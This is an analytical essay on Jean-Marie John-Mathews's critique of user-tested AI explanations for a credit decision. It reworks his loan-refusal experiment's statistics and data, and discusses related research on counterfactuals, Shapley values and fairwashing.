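# Jean-Marie John-Mathews's critique of the empirical turn in AI interpretability

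## Choosing AI explanations by testing them on users

Jean-Marie John-Mathews's 2021 paper *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* is about the explanations that companies give for the decisions of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. John-Mathews argues that a company that tests several explanations on users and keeps the one they receive best will tend to choose one that hides discrimination. Explanations would then hinder ethical AI, although many people expect them to promote it.

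John-Mathews wrote the paper as a doctoral researcher at Institut Mines-Télécom Business School and Université Paris-Saclay. He came to the subject as a data scientist with master's degrees in economics and philosophy, according to a profile by the school aivancity. All figures below come from the September 2021 preprint. The final version, John-Mathews (2022), was published in January 2022 in volume 174 of *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Its abstract has the same thesis and adds a sociological framing.

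The paper belongs to a doctoral thesis, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Practice* (2021), which offers four critiques of technical tools for AI ethics, according to Institut Louis Bachelier's notice of the thesis defense. The first is that methods for explaining a complex model after the fact have limits, which matches a companion short paper, *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021). The second, which matches the 2021 paper discussed here, is that user-tested explanations are a poor way to make AI systems reveal their own biases. The third is that methods against discrimination hand power to experts, and the fourth is that AI weakens the institutions that give social criticism a stable form. In a poster from early in the doctorate, John-Mathews, Balagué and Cardon (2020) noted that users overstate their ethical preferences about digital technology. This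 matters for his later experiment, which relies on what 800 people reported about a loan refusal they had only imagined.

### Three explanations of one refusal

The imagined applicant asks a bank for a loan of 1,500 euros over 26 months, with instalments that would take 4% of disposable income. The applicant has worked for five years and owns a car, and the bank has approved one earlier loan. An algorithm rejects the application. In half of the experiment's versions, the algorithm also takes gender into account, and the applicant is a woman.

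One way to explain the refusal is to use a model simple enough for people to read, which John-Mathews calls a transparent model. His is a logistic regression with whole-number weights, a statistical model that amounts to adding up points. The bank lends if the total exceeds 210. In the version without gender, the applicant's points are these:

| Input | Applicant | Points | Points for other answers |
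|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | €1,500 | 43 | 37 to 52 |
| Loan duration | 26 months | 9 | 0 (36 months or more) to 37 (under 6 months) |
| Instalment as share of disposable income | 4% | 36 | 36 to 39 |
| Time in employment | 5 years | 42 | 31 to 41 |
| Property | Car | 38 | 37 to 48 |
| Earlier approvals at this bank | One | 33 | 37 |
| **Total** | | **201** | |

This table contains the whole rule, so someone who has it can check the sum and work out what would have changed the answer. A loan of between six and twelve months would earn 19 points instead of 9, raising the total to 211, which is just enough. Asking for 3,000 to 4,000 euros would bring the total to 210, one point short.

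The version with gender adds a row that gives men 39 points and women 37. The preprint mistakenly repeats the total of 201 under this longer table, with the same six numbers as before and no entry for gender. The rows actually add up to 243 for this applicant, well above the threshold. Even if 201 were right, the two extra points for being a man would not have secured the loan. If participants saw the table as it appears in the appendix, a careful reader would have learned that the bank gives women fewer points, and also that this difference could not account for the refusal.

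Many models are too complex for a table of this kind. For these, engineers use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has made its decision. The complex model in the experiment is a small neural network with two layers of ten units. John-Mathews explains its refusal in two ways.

A Shapley explanation gives each input a share of the credit or blame for one decision. He takes the method from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who adapted an idea from the theory of cooperative games. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sets it out, the original problem is how to divide a surplus among the players who produced it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the surplus is the gap between the model's prediction for this applicant and its average prediction. The share of input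 $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $p$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when the inputs in $S$ take this applicant's values and the others vary. The bracket is what input $j$ adds once the inputs in $S$ are in place. That amount can depend on which inputs came first, so the formula averages it over every order in which they could arrive.

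An invented example with two inputs shows the arithmetic. Let the model's estimate of the applicant's risk, on which the refusal depends, be 30% on average. It is 40% once the model knows only her gender, 50% once it knows only the duration, and 70% once it knows both. If gender comes first it adds 10 points, and if it comes second it adds 20 (from 50 to 70). Its share is the average:

$$\phi_{\text{gender}}=\tfrac12(40-30)+\tfrac12(70-50)=15$$

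$$\phi_{\text{duration}}=\tfrac12(50-30)+\tfrac12(70-40)=25$$

The shares add up to 40 percentage points, the gap between 30% and 70%. Game theorists call this property efficiency. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes the Shapley method as the only one of its type that combines efficiency with symmetry, additivity, and a zero share for inputs that make no difference.

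Participants in the experiment saw the result as a bar chart, with green bars for inputs that had helped the application, red bars for inputs that had hurt it, and longer bars for more influence. The woman could see from such a chart that her gender counted against her, but not whether it decided the outcome. Suppose, in the invented example, that half of the customers are women. A man who wants the same duration then has a risk of 30%, since 30% and 70% average out to the 50% above. He would get the loan from a bank that refuses everyone above 60% but not from one that refuses everyone above 25%, yet gender gets 15 points in both cases.

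A counterfactual explanation instead identifies a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. For the same refusal, participants read that the algorithm would have accepted a loan of less than 12 months, or an amount between 3,000 and 4,000 euros. The second suggestion is odd because the applicant wanted only 1,500 euros, but it is what the method found in the trained network. John-Mathews limited his counterfactuals to actionable features, meaning inputs that the applicant could change, so gender never appears in them and the wording is identical whether or not the decision is sexist. He could have designed them differently, since "Had you been a man, the bank would have accepted" is also a valid counterfactual, and it is the one that matters most for the woman in the sexist version.

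### From a missing definition to user tests

All three explain a refusal, and a bank has to pick one. The empirical turn is John-Mathews's name for one way of choosing, and he reconstructs the reasoning behind it from earlier work.

The empirical turn starts from the difficulty of defining a good explanation. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that researchers often called their models interpretable without defining the term. They wanted interpretability for several reasons, including trust, the discovery of causes and fair decisions, which do not always require the same thing. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on psychology and philosophy. From his reading of more than 250 publications, he concluded that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. He also found that they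 expect one or two causes selected from many, and that people fit their explanations to what the listener seems to believe.

John-Mathews cites Miller and Lipton as evidence of a consensus that explanations depend on context, meaning who receives them, why, when and where, and through what kind of interface. Miller supports this well, but Lipton's point is a little different. He thought that "interpretability" covered several ideas, and he asked authors to define it before making claims about it. That request leaves open how much an explanation depends on its audience.

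Even if nobody can define interpretability in the abstract, researchers can still test how explanations affect people. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that the field relied on the principle "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds of test. In the first, experts use the explanations in their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. In the second, lay people do simplified tasks, such as predicting the model's output or just choosing the better of two explanations. In the third, researchers measure a proxy, such as the size of the model, instead of testing people, once other studies have shown that the proxy is good.

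Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, stated the idea most precisely by treating interpretability as a latent property, which researchers can know only through its effects on what users do. Their experiments are also the best argument for the turn, because they revealed an effect that few designers would have predicted without testing. Some 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone received the same predictions, but only some participants saw the model's internal weights. Those who saw a clear model with only two inputs were better at guessing what it would predict. Yet people who saw the weights were worse at catching the model's big mistakes, such as a price far too high for an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The weights probably gave them too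 much information, since the difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual apartments.

Such tests were rare at the time. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, reviewed a workshop reading list on the subject and found that only four of 17 relevant papers had evaluated their work with data on human behaviour. They feared that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves. They also reported a finding from psychology that people care less about whether the stated cause is true than about whether the explanation is useful, relevant and simple, which complicates relying on users to judge explanations.

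In the last step, the designer selects an explanation. The designer lists the effects it should have on users, such as understanding or trust, which John-Mathews calls desiderata, then tests several explanations and keeps the one that scores best. John-Mathews compares this with machine learning, which also proceeds by trial and error against a target fixed in advance. He also calls this approach the liberal turn because it leaves the choice to those who build the systems, with no outside rule about what an explanation must contain.

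This last step comes more from John-Mathews than from the authors he cites. They wanted tests so that designers would stop trusting their own intuitions, and many of the tests they had in mind have right answers. For example, a person who has to predict the model's next decision will do badly with a misleading explanation, however pleasant it is. Asking people which explanation they prefer doesn't protect against misleading explanations in this way. Lipton had already warned in 2016 about explanations that designers optimise "to placate subjective demands". He compared them to explanations in hiring and college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" can disguise racial discrimination.

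### Denunciatory power

John-Mathews sees a conflict between the empirical turn, which lets explanations vary with their audience, and ethical principles, which he thinks should not vary with context. If a decision is sexist, he argues, a good explanation should reveal this to anyone, whatever their education and whatever technical method produced the explanation. He regards the conflict as a major issue for the future of ethical AI.

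Whether a decision is sexist can be a fact independent of any audience, even if different people need different explanations to see it. A lawyer may want the points table, while another applicant may get more from a single sentence. The conflict comes from a further demand that everyone should be equally able to recognise the wrong. John-Mathews makes this demand because he is concerned about inequality. If only some people can spot discrimination from the explanation they receive, the others lose a means of protesting against it.

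His proposal is to add one more desideratum, which he names denunciatory power: the capacity of an explanation to reveal an unethical decision to the person who receives it. He calls such a decision an ethical incident, and in the experiment the incident is a loan refused because the applicant is a woman. To measure the capacity he uses what he terms negative reception, which has four parts: low perceived fairness, low trust, critical comments, and the wish to contest the decision. If $R$ stands for any one of these, the denunciatory power of an explanation $e$ is in effect

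$$D(e)=R(e,\text{ incident})-R(e,\text{ no incident})$$

An explanation's denunciatory power depends on how much more often it annoys people when the bank discriminates than when it does not. For example (with invented figures again), an explanation that annoys 60% of people in both cases has none, while one that annoys 50% when the bank discriminates and 30% when it does not has a good deal.

Doshi-Velez and Kim had already proposed judging explanations by whether they reduce discrimination, and had imagined a collection of loan cases in which a system helps a lawyer deal with discrimination. John-Mathews moves the test from the lawyer to the applicant. His measure, negative reception, is less direct than that of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who could see whether participants had caught a mistake by comparing each person's own price with the model's. Negative reception measures displeasure,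 and someone can be displeased without having noticed any sexism, or notice it and not complain.

John-Mathews's objection applies even to explanation methods that are numerically stable. The woman who learns that a shorter loan would have gone through may have learned something true, and the method may give the same answer every time, but she still can't tell from it that the bank refused her because of her gender. Numerical instability is a separate, better-known complaint. Lipton gives the example of a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image on which a model's answer depends, where moving a single pixel can produce a very different map. John-Mathews does not claim that Shapley values or counterfactuals behave like this.

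## The loan-refusal experiment and its results

John-Mathews measured denunciatory power over two weeks in June 2020 with 800 people from a consumer panel run by the survey company Kantar. John-Mathews split them into eight groups of 100. Four groups read that the algorithm used gender and that the applicant was a woman, and the other four read nothing about gender. In each set of four, one group got no explanation, one the points table, one the Shapley bar chart, and one the counterfactuals.

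John-Mathews used quotas to make each group representative of the population in gender and age, and he checked that the groups did not differ in education or occupation. He excluded the 10% of participants whose answers to questions about the text showed that they had not read it carefully.

The companion paper casts some doubt on this design. It reports only the four ordinary scenarios, tested on 400 people in France, and describes the sexist scenarios as a repeat of the study, still under way with 400 more people. If the two halves took place at different times, participants were randomly assigned to an explanation but not to a sexist or ordinary refusal. Every figure for denunciatory power compares the two halves, so other differences between them could affect the results. The preprint does not mention a repeat and dates all 800 responses to the same two weeks.

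### The applicant and the data

Both models learned from a widely used set of bank records, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994). It covers 1,000 borrowers, with 20 facts about each and a label of good or bad credit risk. According to the companion paper, the logistic regression behind the points table and the neural network behind the other two explanations both had an AUC of 0.8, which means that each model correctly ranks one good and one bad borrower, picked at random, 80% of the time.

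John-Mathews wanted a real case, so he searched the records for a woman his algorithm refused but would have accepted if she were a man. He picked the one whose estimated probability of default was most affected by her being a woman. The companion paper uses the same applicant but gives a different reason for choosing her, which is that the post-hoc explanation was the same for both models. One person could meet both conditions, but he doesn't explain how he combined them.

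A more basic problem with the search is that the records do not show who is a woman. They combine sex and marital status in one variable, and the original documentation described its codes wrongly. According to the corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), single men share a code with women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex. The "woman" in the experiment may have been a single man. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, found that many other studies had also extracted sex from this variable, some of them years after the correction.

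Other details of the case are also misleading. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and the amounts are in German marks, altered by an unpublished formula. The "4%" instalment rate is actually a category number. The count of loans at the bank includes the current one, so a borrower with a "1" had no earlier loan there, but participants read that the bank had approved one before.

This weakens the claim that the experiment simulates a realistic sexist incident, though it doesn't invalidate the participants' reactions, since they responded to the story they were given. The small instalments may also have made the refusal look harsher than it was, because turning down such a loan seems unreasonable even without any sexism.

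### What participants saw and answered

Unlike the ordinary versions, the sexist versions list "Gender: Female" in their introduction among the facts that the algorithm uses, so even people who got no explanation could suspect discrimination. Men who saw the sexist versions also had to imagine being a woman, whereas men in the ordinary groups could imagine themselves.

The ordinary algorithm could still treat women worse if its other inputs were related to gender. John-Mathews accepts this but considers it harmless for the experiment, because none of his explanations would have shown it.

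After reading about the refusal, participants rated the fairness of the decision, their trust in it and their wish to contest it. They could also write a comment. Across all eight groups, 46% wrote a critical comment and the rest wrote nothing. The lack of positive comments is to be expected after a refusal.

John-Mathews sorted the critical comments into internal and external criticisms. An internal criticism disputes how the algorithm reached its result, for example by pointing out that the applicant has worked for five years. An external criticism rejects the decision without addressing the calculation, as in "A banking decision should be more humane". Internal criticisms made up 74% of the total.

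### The main results

The preprint contains these results, with the sexist refusal first in each cell and the ordinary one second:

| Explanation | Critical comments | Fairness | Trust | Wish to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% / not reported | 3.48 / not reported | 3.38 / not reported | 58% / not reported |
| Points table | 51% / 35% | 3.4 / 3.7 | 3.7 / 3.7 | 55% / 39% |
| Shapley | 55% / 44% | 3.3 / 3.7 | 3.3 / 3.7 | 66% / 43% |
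| Counterfactual | 38% / 39% | 3.5 / 3.5 | 3.7 / 3.6 | 37% / 20% |

The pattern is clearest in the comments. When the decision was sexist, critical comments were 16 percentage points more common with the points table and 11 points more common with the Shapley chart. With the counterfactuals, which left gender out by design, there was practically no difference.

John-Mathews then compared the explanations within the sexist half. Critical comments fell from 55% with no explanation to 38% with counterfactuals (p = 0.016). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the explanation made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Neither the points table nor the Shapley chart differed significantly from no explanation on any measure. He concludes that counterfactuals have the lowest denunciatory power and that a company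 wanting to minimize criticism would choose them.

In this comparison, however, the counterfactuals and the points table both scored 3.45 on fairness and 3.7 on trust. The counterfactuals' advantage was in the comments and possibly in the wish to contest the refusal.

The results leave out one of the eight groups, the people who read about the ordinary refusal and got no explanation, but their rate of critical comments can be worked out from the other figures. An overall rate of 46% means about 368 critical comments among 800 people. The seven reported groups wrote 317 of them, which leaves about 51 for the missing group of 100, or between 47 and 55 allowing for rounding. So without any explanation, critical comments rose only from about 51% to 55% when the introduction mentioned gender. This suggests that the introduction alone alerted few people, and that most of the 16-point rise with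 the points table came from the table.

### Do the numbers support the conclusions?

The calculations from here on are not John-Mathews's own, but they use only his published figures.

The percentages for the wish to contest are most likely average scores. With the Shapley chart they are 66% and 43%, and John-Mathews reports p = 0.15. If 66 of 100 people in one group and 43 of 100 in the other had wanted to contest the decision, the p-value would be about 0.001, so the percentages cannot be shares of participants. Participants answered on a scale from −2 to 2, and an average of 0.66 could appear in the table as 66%. If individual answers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1.1, averages of 0.66 and 0.43 would give roughly the reported p-value. The same assumption roughly reproduces the other legible p-values for this measure.

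If the figures were shares of people, the counterfactuals' rise from 20% to 37% would be significant (p of about 0.008), and the counterfactuals would have denunciatory power after all. As averages, the figures show no significant rise. But the increase is still as large as the points table's, from 39 to 55, so on this measure the counterfactuals are not the weakest explanation.

The ratings of fairness and trust have a similar problem. The preprint describes them as running from −2 to 2, yet all the averages are above 3. The companion paper used a scale from 1 to 7, which would explain these averages. On that scale, an average of 3.3 or 3.7 would be slightly below the neutral answer of 4.

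John-Mathews also writes that only the Shapley explanations have significant denunciatory power. His own results contradict this, since the points-table explanation has p = 0.02 for critical comments, while the Shapley chart's 11-point rise in such comments is not significant. The case for the Shapley chart rests on ratings of fairness and trust, which both fell from 3.7 to 3.3. Ratings in the companion paper suggest a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.5. With 100 people in each group, a fall of 0.4 then has a borderline p-value of about 0.03 to 0.06.

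Three explanations and four measures make twelve such tests. Even if no explanation had any effect, a few tests in a hundred would look significant by luck, so researchers who run many tests usually demand stronger evidence from each. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which here gives a limit of about 0.004. Neither the result for the points table nor the drop in comments from 55% to 38%, which belongs to a second set of twelve tests, meets that limit. The correction is stricter than necessary when the measures overlap, as these do, but the p-values of 0.02 and 0.016 are several times too high.

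Across the points-table and Shapley-chart groups combined, 53% of people made critical comments after the sexist refusal, compared with 39.5% after the ordinary one (p ≈ 0.007). I put more weight on this result than on any single row of the table, because it uses 400 people and matches the simple expectation that people complain more when an explanation shows them that gender counted against the applicant.

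His main claim, however, is that the explanations differ from one another, and testing that requires comparing them directly. Critical comments rose by 16 percentage points with the points table and fell by 1 with the counterfactuals. With 100 people per group, that 17-point gap has a p-value of about 0.08. The p-value for the Shapley chart against the counterfactuals is about 0.22. The results point in the direction John-Mathews expected, but the groups are too small to settle the matter, because an experiment of this size will usually detect a difference between two groups only if it is around 20 percentage points or more.

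### Differences by gender and education

John-Mathews next asked whether denunciatory power depends on who receives the explanation. He dropped the counterfactuals and combined the points table with the Shapley chart, which left about 100 men and 100 women on each side of the comparison. Each cell again has the sexist refusal first:

| Participants | Critical comments | Fairness | Trust | Wish to contest |
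|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 49% / 34% | 3.2 / 3.7 | 3.5 / 3.7 | 61% / 33% |
| Men | 56% / 46% | 3.5 / 3.7 | 3.6 / 3.8 | 60% / 49% |
| Higher education | 62% / 46% | 3.2 / 3.7 | 3.5 / 3.8 | 78% / 47% |
| No higher education | 40% / 31% | 3.5 / 3.7 | 3.6 / 3.6 | 36% / 32% |

The rise in critical comments was significant among women (p = 0.03) but not among men. John-Mathews infers that the explanations have more denunciatory power for women, who may be more sensitive to sexism. But a significant result in one group and not the other does not show that the groups differ. Women's critical comments rose by 15 points and men's by 10, and a direct test of that 5-point difference gives p ≈ 0.6. Men criticised the sexist decision more often than women did, but their rate rose less because they also criticised the ordinary refusal more often.

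The evidence for an effect of education is also weak. Critical comments rose by 16 points among people with higher education (p = 0.01) and by 9 points among the others (p = 0.2), but the difference between those rises is not significant (p of about 0.5). The wish to contest rose by 31 in the first group and by 4 in the second. If these figures are averages, as they appear to be, that wider gap is not significant either. John-Mathews nevertheless kept the preprint's wording in the published abstract, which describes denunciatory power as "highly dependent" on context and gives gender and education as examples.

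A firmer finding is that the kind of criticism people made varied with education. Among participants without higher education, 43% of critical comments were external, compared with 17% among those with higher education. Even if John-Mathews counted only the comments from these two explanations, roughly 185 in all, a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. He suggests that noticing sexism requires internal criticism, because one has to look at how the algorithm reached its decision, and that education makes people better at this.

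The inference from internal criticism to noticing sexism is weak, though. Both of John-Mathews's examples of internal criticism are about income, employment and earlier loans, not gender. He does not report how many comments mentioned gender, which would have been the most direct evidence of denunciation in the experiment.

John-Mathews already had a way to test what people noticed, because in the companion paper he asked participants questions with right answers, such as whether their instalment rate had counted for or against them. People who had seen the Shapley chart averaged 1.52 out of 2 on such questions, compared with 1.06 for people without an explanation. Asking the same question about gender would have separated those who recognised the discrimination from those who were merely annoyed.

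### An error in the points table

The mistaken total in the sexist version of the points table matters here too, because it affects the explanation with the largest rise in critical comments. These are the applicant's points in that version:

| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Loan of €1,500 | 44 |
| Duration of 26 months | 9 |
| Instalment of 4% | 35 |
| Five years in employment | 41 |
| Woman | 37 (a man gets 39) |
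| Car | 44 |
| One earlier approval | 33 |
| **Total** | **243** |

With a limit of 210, the bank should have accepted every applicant, including her, because even the worst possible answers add up to 211 points.

John-Mathews probably carried the limit over from the version without gender. For a woman to be refused and an otherwise identical man accepted, as the story requires, the limit would have to be 243 or 244, so that the two points for gender decide the outcome.

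Participants may have seen a corrected table, or a sentence saying that women get fewer points, since John-Mathews writes that the scenario "mentioned" this. If they saw the table as printed, some may have complained that the sum was wrong. He would have counted that as an internal criticism, which would have raised the points table's denunciatory power even if no one had objected to sexism.

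## Whether user testing favours explanations that hide discrimination

Even if counterfactuals do draw the least criticism, it doesn't follow that companies will use them to hide discrimination. John-Mathews gets to that conclusion in four steps:

1. Criticism makes an algorithm less valuable to its owner, who therefore wants less of it.
2. The owner tests several explanations on users and keeps the one that reduces criticism most.
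3. The explanation that reduces criticism most is also the one that reveals least about discrimination.
4. The company therefore ends up hiding discrimination, even if nobody there intended to.

The experiment tests only whether explanations that draw little criticism also reveal little. All 800 participants played customers, not designers, so the claim that companies would choose such explanations is an assumption.

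This assumption is plausible for a bank that treats complaints as a cost. But complaints can also help a bank by alerting it to a sexist model before a court or a journalist does. The law can also limit the bank's choice of explanation. Pi (2023) points out in *Beyond XAI* that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected applicants to the main reasons for the refusal. Two suggestions about the size and length of the loan might not count as reasons.

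John-Mathews's argument also has a logical gap, because an explanation can have more denunciatory power than another and still draw fewer complaints. He sees a direct conflict between denunciatory power and the company's goal because he measures denunciatory power through the same complaints that the company wants to avoid. But denunciatory power is the difference between two complaint rates, while the company cares about its total number of complaints. In an invented example, one explanation leads 20% of people to complain after an ordinary refusal and 40% after a sexist one, while another leads 45% to complain in both cases. The first has far more denunciatory power, and a company that wanted few complaints would still prefer it.

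Something like this happens in his own results. The points table drew slightly fewer critical comments than the counterfactuals after the ordinary refusal (35% against 39%) and more after the sexist one (51% against 38%). A bank that tried both on a mixture of refusals would get fewer critical comments with the counterfactuals only if more than about a quarter of the refusals were sexist. The 4-point gap could easily be chance, so the exact threshold is unreliable. But when John-Mathews worked out which explanation a company would pick, he looked only at the sexist refusals. A company that knowingly tested its explanations on sexist refusals could not plausibly claim that it was hiding them by accident.

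People shown counterfactuals had the least wish to contest the decision, whether or not the refusal was sexist, so a company that went by this measure might choose counterfactuals even if its test included no sexist cases. But sexism changed the wish to contest about as much with counterfactuals as with the points table. The company would be choosing counterfactuals because they make people less inclined to contest refusals in general.

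### Leaving gender out

The most serious objection is that these counterfactuals never mentioned gender, so they could not have revealed sexism to any participant. It is therefore unsurprising that critical comments stayed level, and this result is weak evidence about counterfactuals as a method. Adding the sentence "Had you been a man, you would have been accepted" would have made it explicit that gender decided the outcome, which neither the points table nor the Shapley chart does.

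Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, had already tested explanations of this kind. They asked 160 American crowdworkers to judge a model that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The model used race as an input, and its training data, from Broward County in Florida, had a known racial bias. Half the participants saw a version trained on data corrected to reduce this bias. Each participant judged the model's predictions for six defendants, two of whom would have received the opposite prediction if their race had been different.

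Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation. The counterfactual style listed every single change that would have reversed the prediction, including a change of race. For example, it stated that a defendant named Nolan would have been rated low-risk if he had been white. Another style showed the weight of each input as a row of plus or minus signs. People who read the counterfactuals distinguished more sharply between defendants whose race had decided the prediction and other defendants than people who saw the weights did (p = 0.02). With race included, the ranking is the opposite of the one John-Mathews found.

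Each combination of style and data had only about 20 participants, so the details are uncertain. The study also gives a reason for caution about measuring denunciation by displeasure, since a third of the participants considered the use of race fair or had no view, and the sentence about Nolan did not lower their ratings. Dodge and colleagues concluded that this style exposes discrimination best, but only to people who think using the feature is unfair.

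A defender of John-Mathews can reply that companies are as free as he was to leave gender out, and that they have a respectable reason to do so. Advising a woman to become a man is useless, so a designer who wants helpful counterfactuals will naturally use only features that people can change. If customers then complain less, user testing will favour explanations that omit gender, and discrimination could realistically be hidden without anyone intending it.

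I think the reply succeeds, but it changes the conclusion. The danger is that the company can decide which inputs an explanation may mention, which is also true of other methods. A Shapley chart without the bar for gender might have drawn just as little extra criticism. To find out, John-Mathews would have needed another group of participants who read the counterfactual about gender, so that he could compare two explanations that differed only in what they left out.

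The reply also works only when gender is an explicit input. If a bank discriminates through other inputs related to gender, none of the three explanations would show it, so users in a test would have no revealing explanation to reject.

### Tests with right answers

The argument also depends on what the company tests for. In the companion study, which covered only the ordinary refusal, John-Mathews asked 400 people how well they could use the explanations and then checked whether they were right. They rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the algorithm, knew how to change their application to get the loan, and could predict the answer to a different application. He then tested each ability with two questions, giving a score from 0 to 2. One prediction question was what would happen if the applicant had life insurance instead of a car.

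| Ability | No explanation | Points table | Shapley | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, self-rated (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Understanding, tested (0–2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Changing the application, self-rated | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Changing the application, tested | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Generalising to other cases, self-rated | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
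| Generalising to other cases, tested | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The Shapley chart made people feel they knew how to change their application, but they scored hardly better than people who received no explanation. John-Mathews argues convincingly that this is because the chart shows that the duration of the loan counted against the applicant but not which duration would have been acceptable.

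People who read the counterfactuals felt more able to predict other decisions than people without an explanation, but they were worse at it (scoring 0.56 against 0.78, p = 0.02). John-Mathews suspects that the counterfactuals drew attention to the two inputs they mention and away from the rest. He concludes that they can become "tools of manipulation", a stronger charge than any in the main paper.

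That charge needs more evidence. The p-value of 0.02 comes from one of 18 comparisons with the group that got no explanation, so it could be a fluke. Participants could also answer "I don't know", and he doesn't report how many did, so a low score might mean people were unsure rather than misled, although their higher self-ratings count against this. The evidence is much stronger that the counterfactuals prepare people for other cases less well than the points table does, because the gap between 0.56 and 1.22 is far too large to be chance.

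The choice of questions also influenced the ranking. The colours of the Shapley chart show directly whether an input helped or hurt, which answers the questions on understanding. The points table lists the value of every alternative, which helps with the other questions. The counterfactuals also had an advantage, since they contain both answers on how to change the application (ask for 3,500 euros, or repay within 8 months) almost word for word, but their readers still averaged only about one right answer out of two. Perhaps many did not read carefully, or did not believe that asking for more money could help.

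The Shapley chart scored highest on tested understanding, and the points table scored highest on the ability to act and to generalise. Counterfactuals came first on none of the tests and on only one of the self-ratings, by 4.86 to 4.84. So a company would choose a different explanation if its user study measured understanding instead of complaints, and it would choose one of the two that included gender in the main experiment.

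This is a problem for the claim that the empirical turn itself favours explanations that hide discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, wanted tests of what people can do with an explanation, and such tests would not have picked the counterfactuals here. A narrower claim about incentives still stands, because nothing makes a bank that is free to choose its own desiderata choose understanding, and complaints are easier to count and more closely tied to its profits. It is still unknown whether tests of understanding would favour explanations that expose sexism, because none of the companion study's questions concerned gender.

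### How common is user testing?

John-Mathews writes that engineers and researchers increasingly test explanations on users, but such tests are still unusual in published research. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases that suggested a test on people, such as "user evaluation", and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers, reported one.

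The true share is probably higher, because the search missed user studies that didn't use one of these phrases in their title or abstract. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share only to 7%. But they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five evaluated explanations with users. By either estimate, most researchers who propose an explanation method do not test it on people, so "turn" overstates what has happened in research.

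The few existing studies partly support John-Mathews's worry about the kind of test used. Suh and colleagues found that many only asked people whether they thought something was explainable, or had them compare the new method with an obviously bad alternative. These tests measure approval and would not detect an explanation that people like but misunderstand.

None of this shows what companies do. A bank can test several versions of a refusal letter and count the complaints without publishing the results, so a search of academic papers would miss them. Testing John-Mathews's prediction requires evidence from inside companies, which neither he nor Suh and colleagues have.

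### Many explanations of the same decision

A company can also end up with a flattering explanation without testing any on users, because every decision has many possible explanations. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations, such as engineers looking for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, in which the two sides want different things. Its main example of an adversarial situation is a bank that has refused a loan to a customer who suspects discrimination. The bank provides the explanation and has no interest in helping the customer's case.

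The bank has many possible explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues applied four well-known methods to one model's prediction about one person and got different answers about which input mattered most. Each method also involves choices. For example, a Shapley explanation compares the applicant with an average, so the result depends on whose data the average includes. In a small artificial example, changing the comparison group moved almost all of the credit from one input to another.

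They also used the same German credit records as John-Mathews. With a common type of complex model, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each borrower. Even when two models had reached the same decision about a typical borrower, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that were true of one were true of the other.

John-Mathews compared only three explanations. A provider with more to choose from can more easily make the selection he describes. For example, a bank with 100 true counterfactuals can leave out any that mention gender without telling the customer anything false. The customer cannot object that the bank picked the wrong one, because there is no agreed way to decide which is right. Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations are to some extent incontestable. They show that providers have this freedom, but did not study whether companies use it or how customers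 respond.

Some companies might go further and deceive people on purpose. Pi describes research that altered a biased model so that popular methods, including Shapley explanations, gave innocent-looking accounts of it. Using explanations to make an unfair model look fair is called fairwashing, and John-Mathews cites earlier warnings about it. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) call fairwashing a structural risk of all post-hoc explanations. They argue that if a method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, there is always a fair model and an unfair one that it explains in the same way, so an explanation that shows no bias cannot prove that a model is fair.

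Their argument relies on a model that behaves well when auditors examine it and badly with real customers. It shows that auditors cannot rule out deception, but not how often companies deceive. The process John-Mathews describes requires no deception, since the bank can describe its model accurately and every explanation can be true. This makes the process harder to object to and perhaps more common, but there is also less evidence that it happens.

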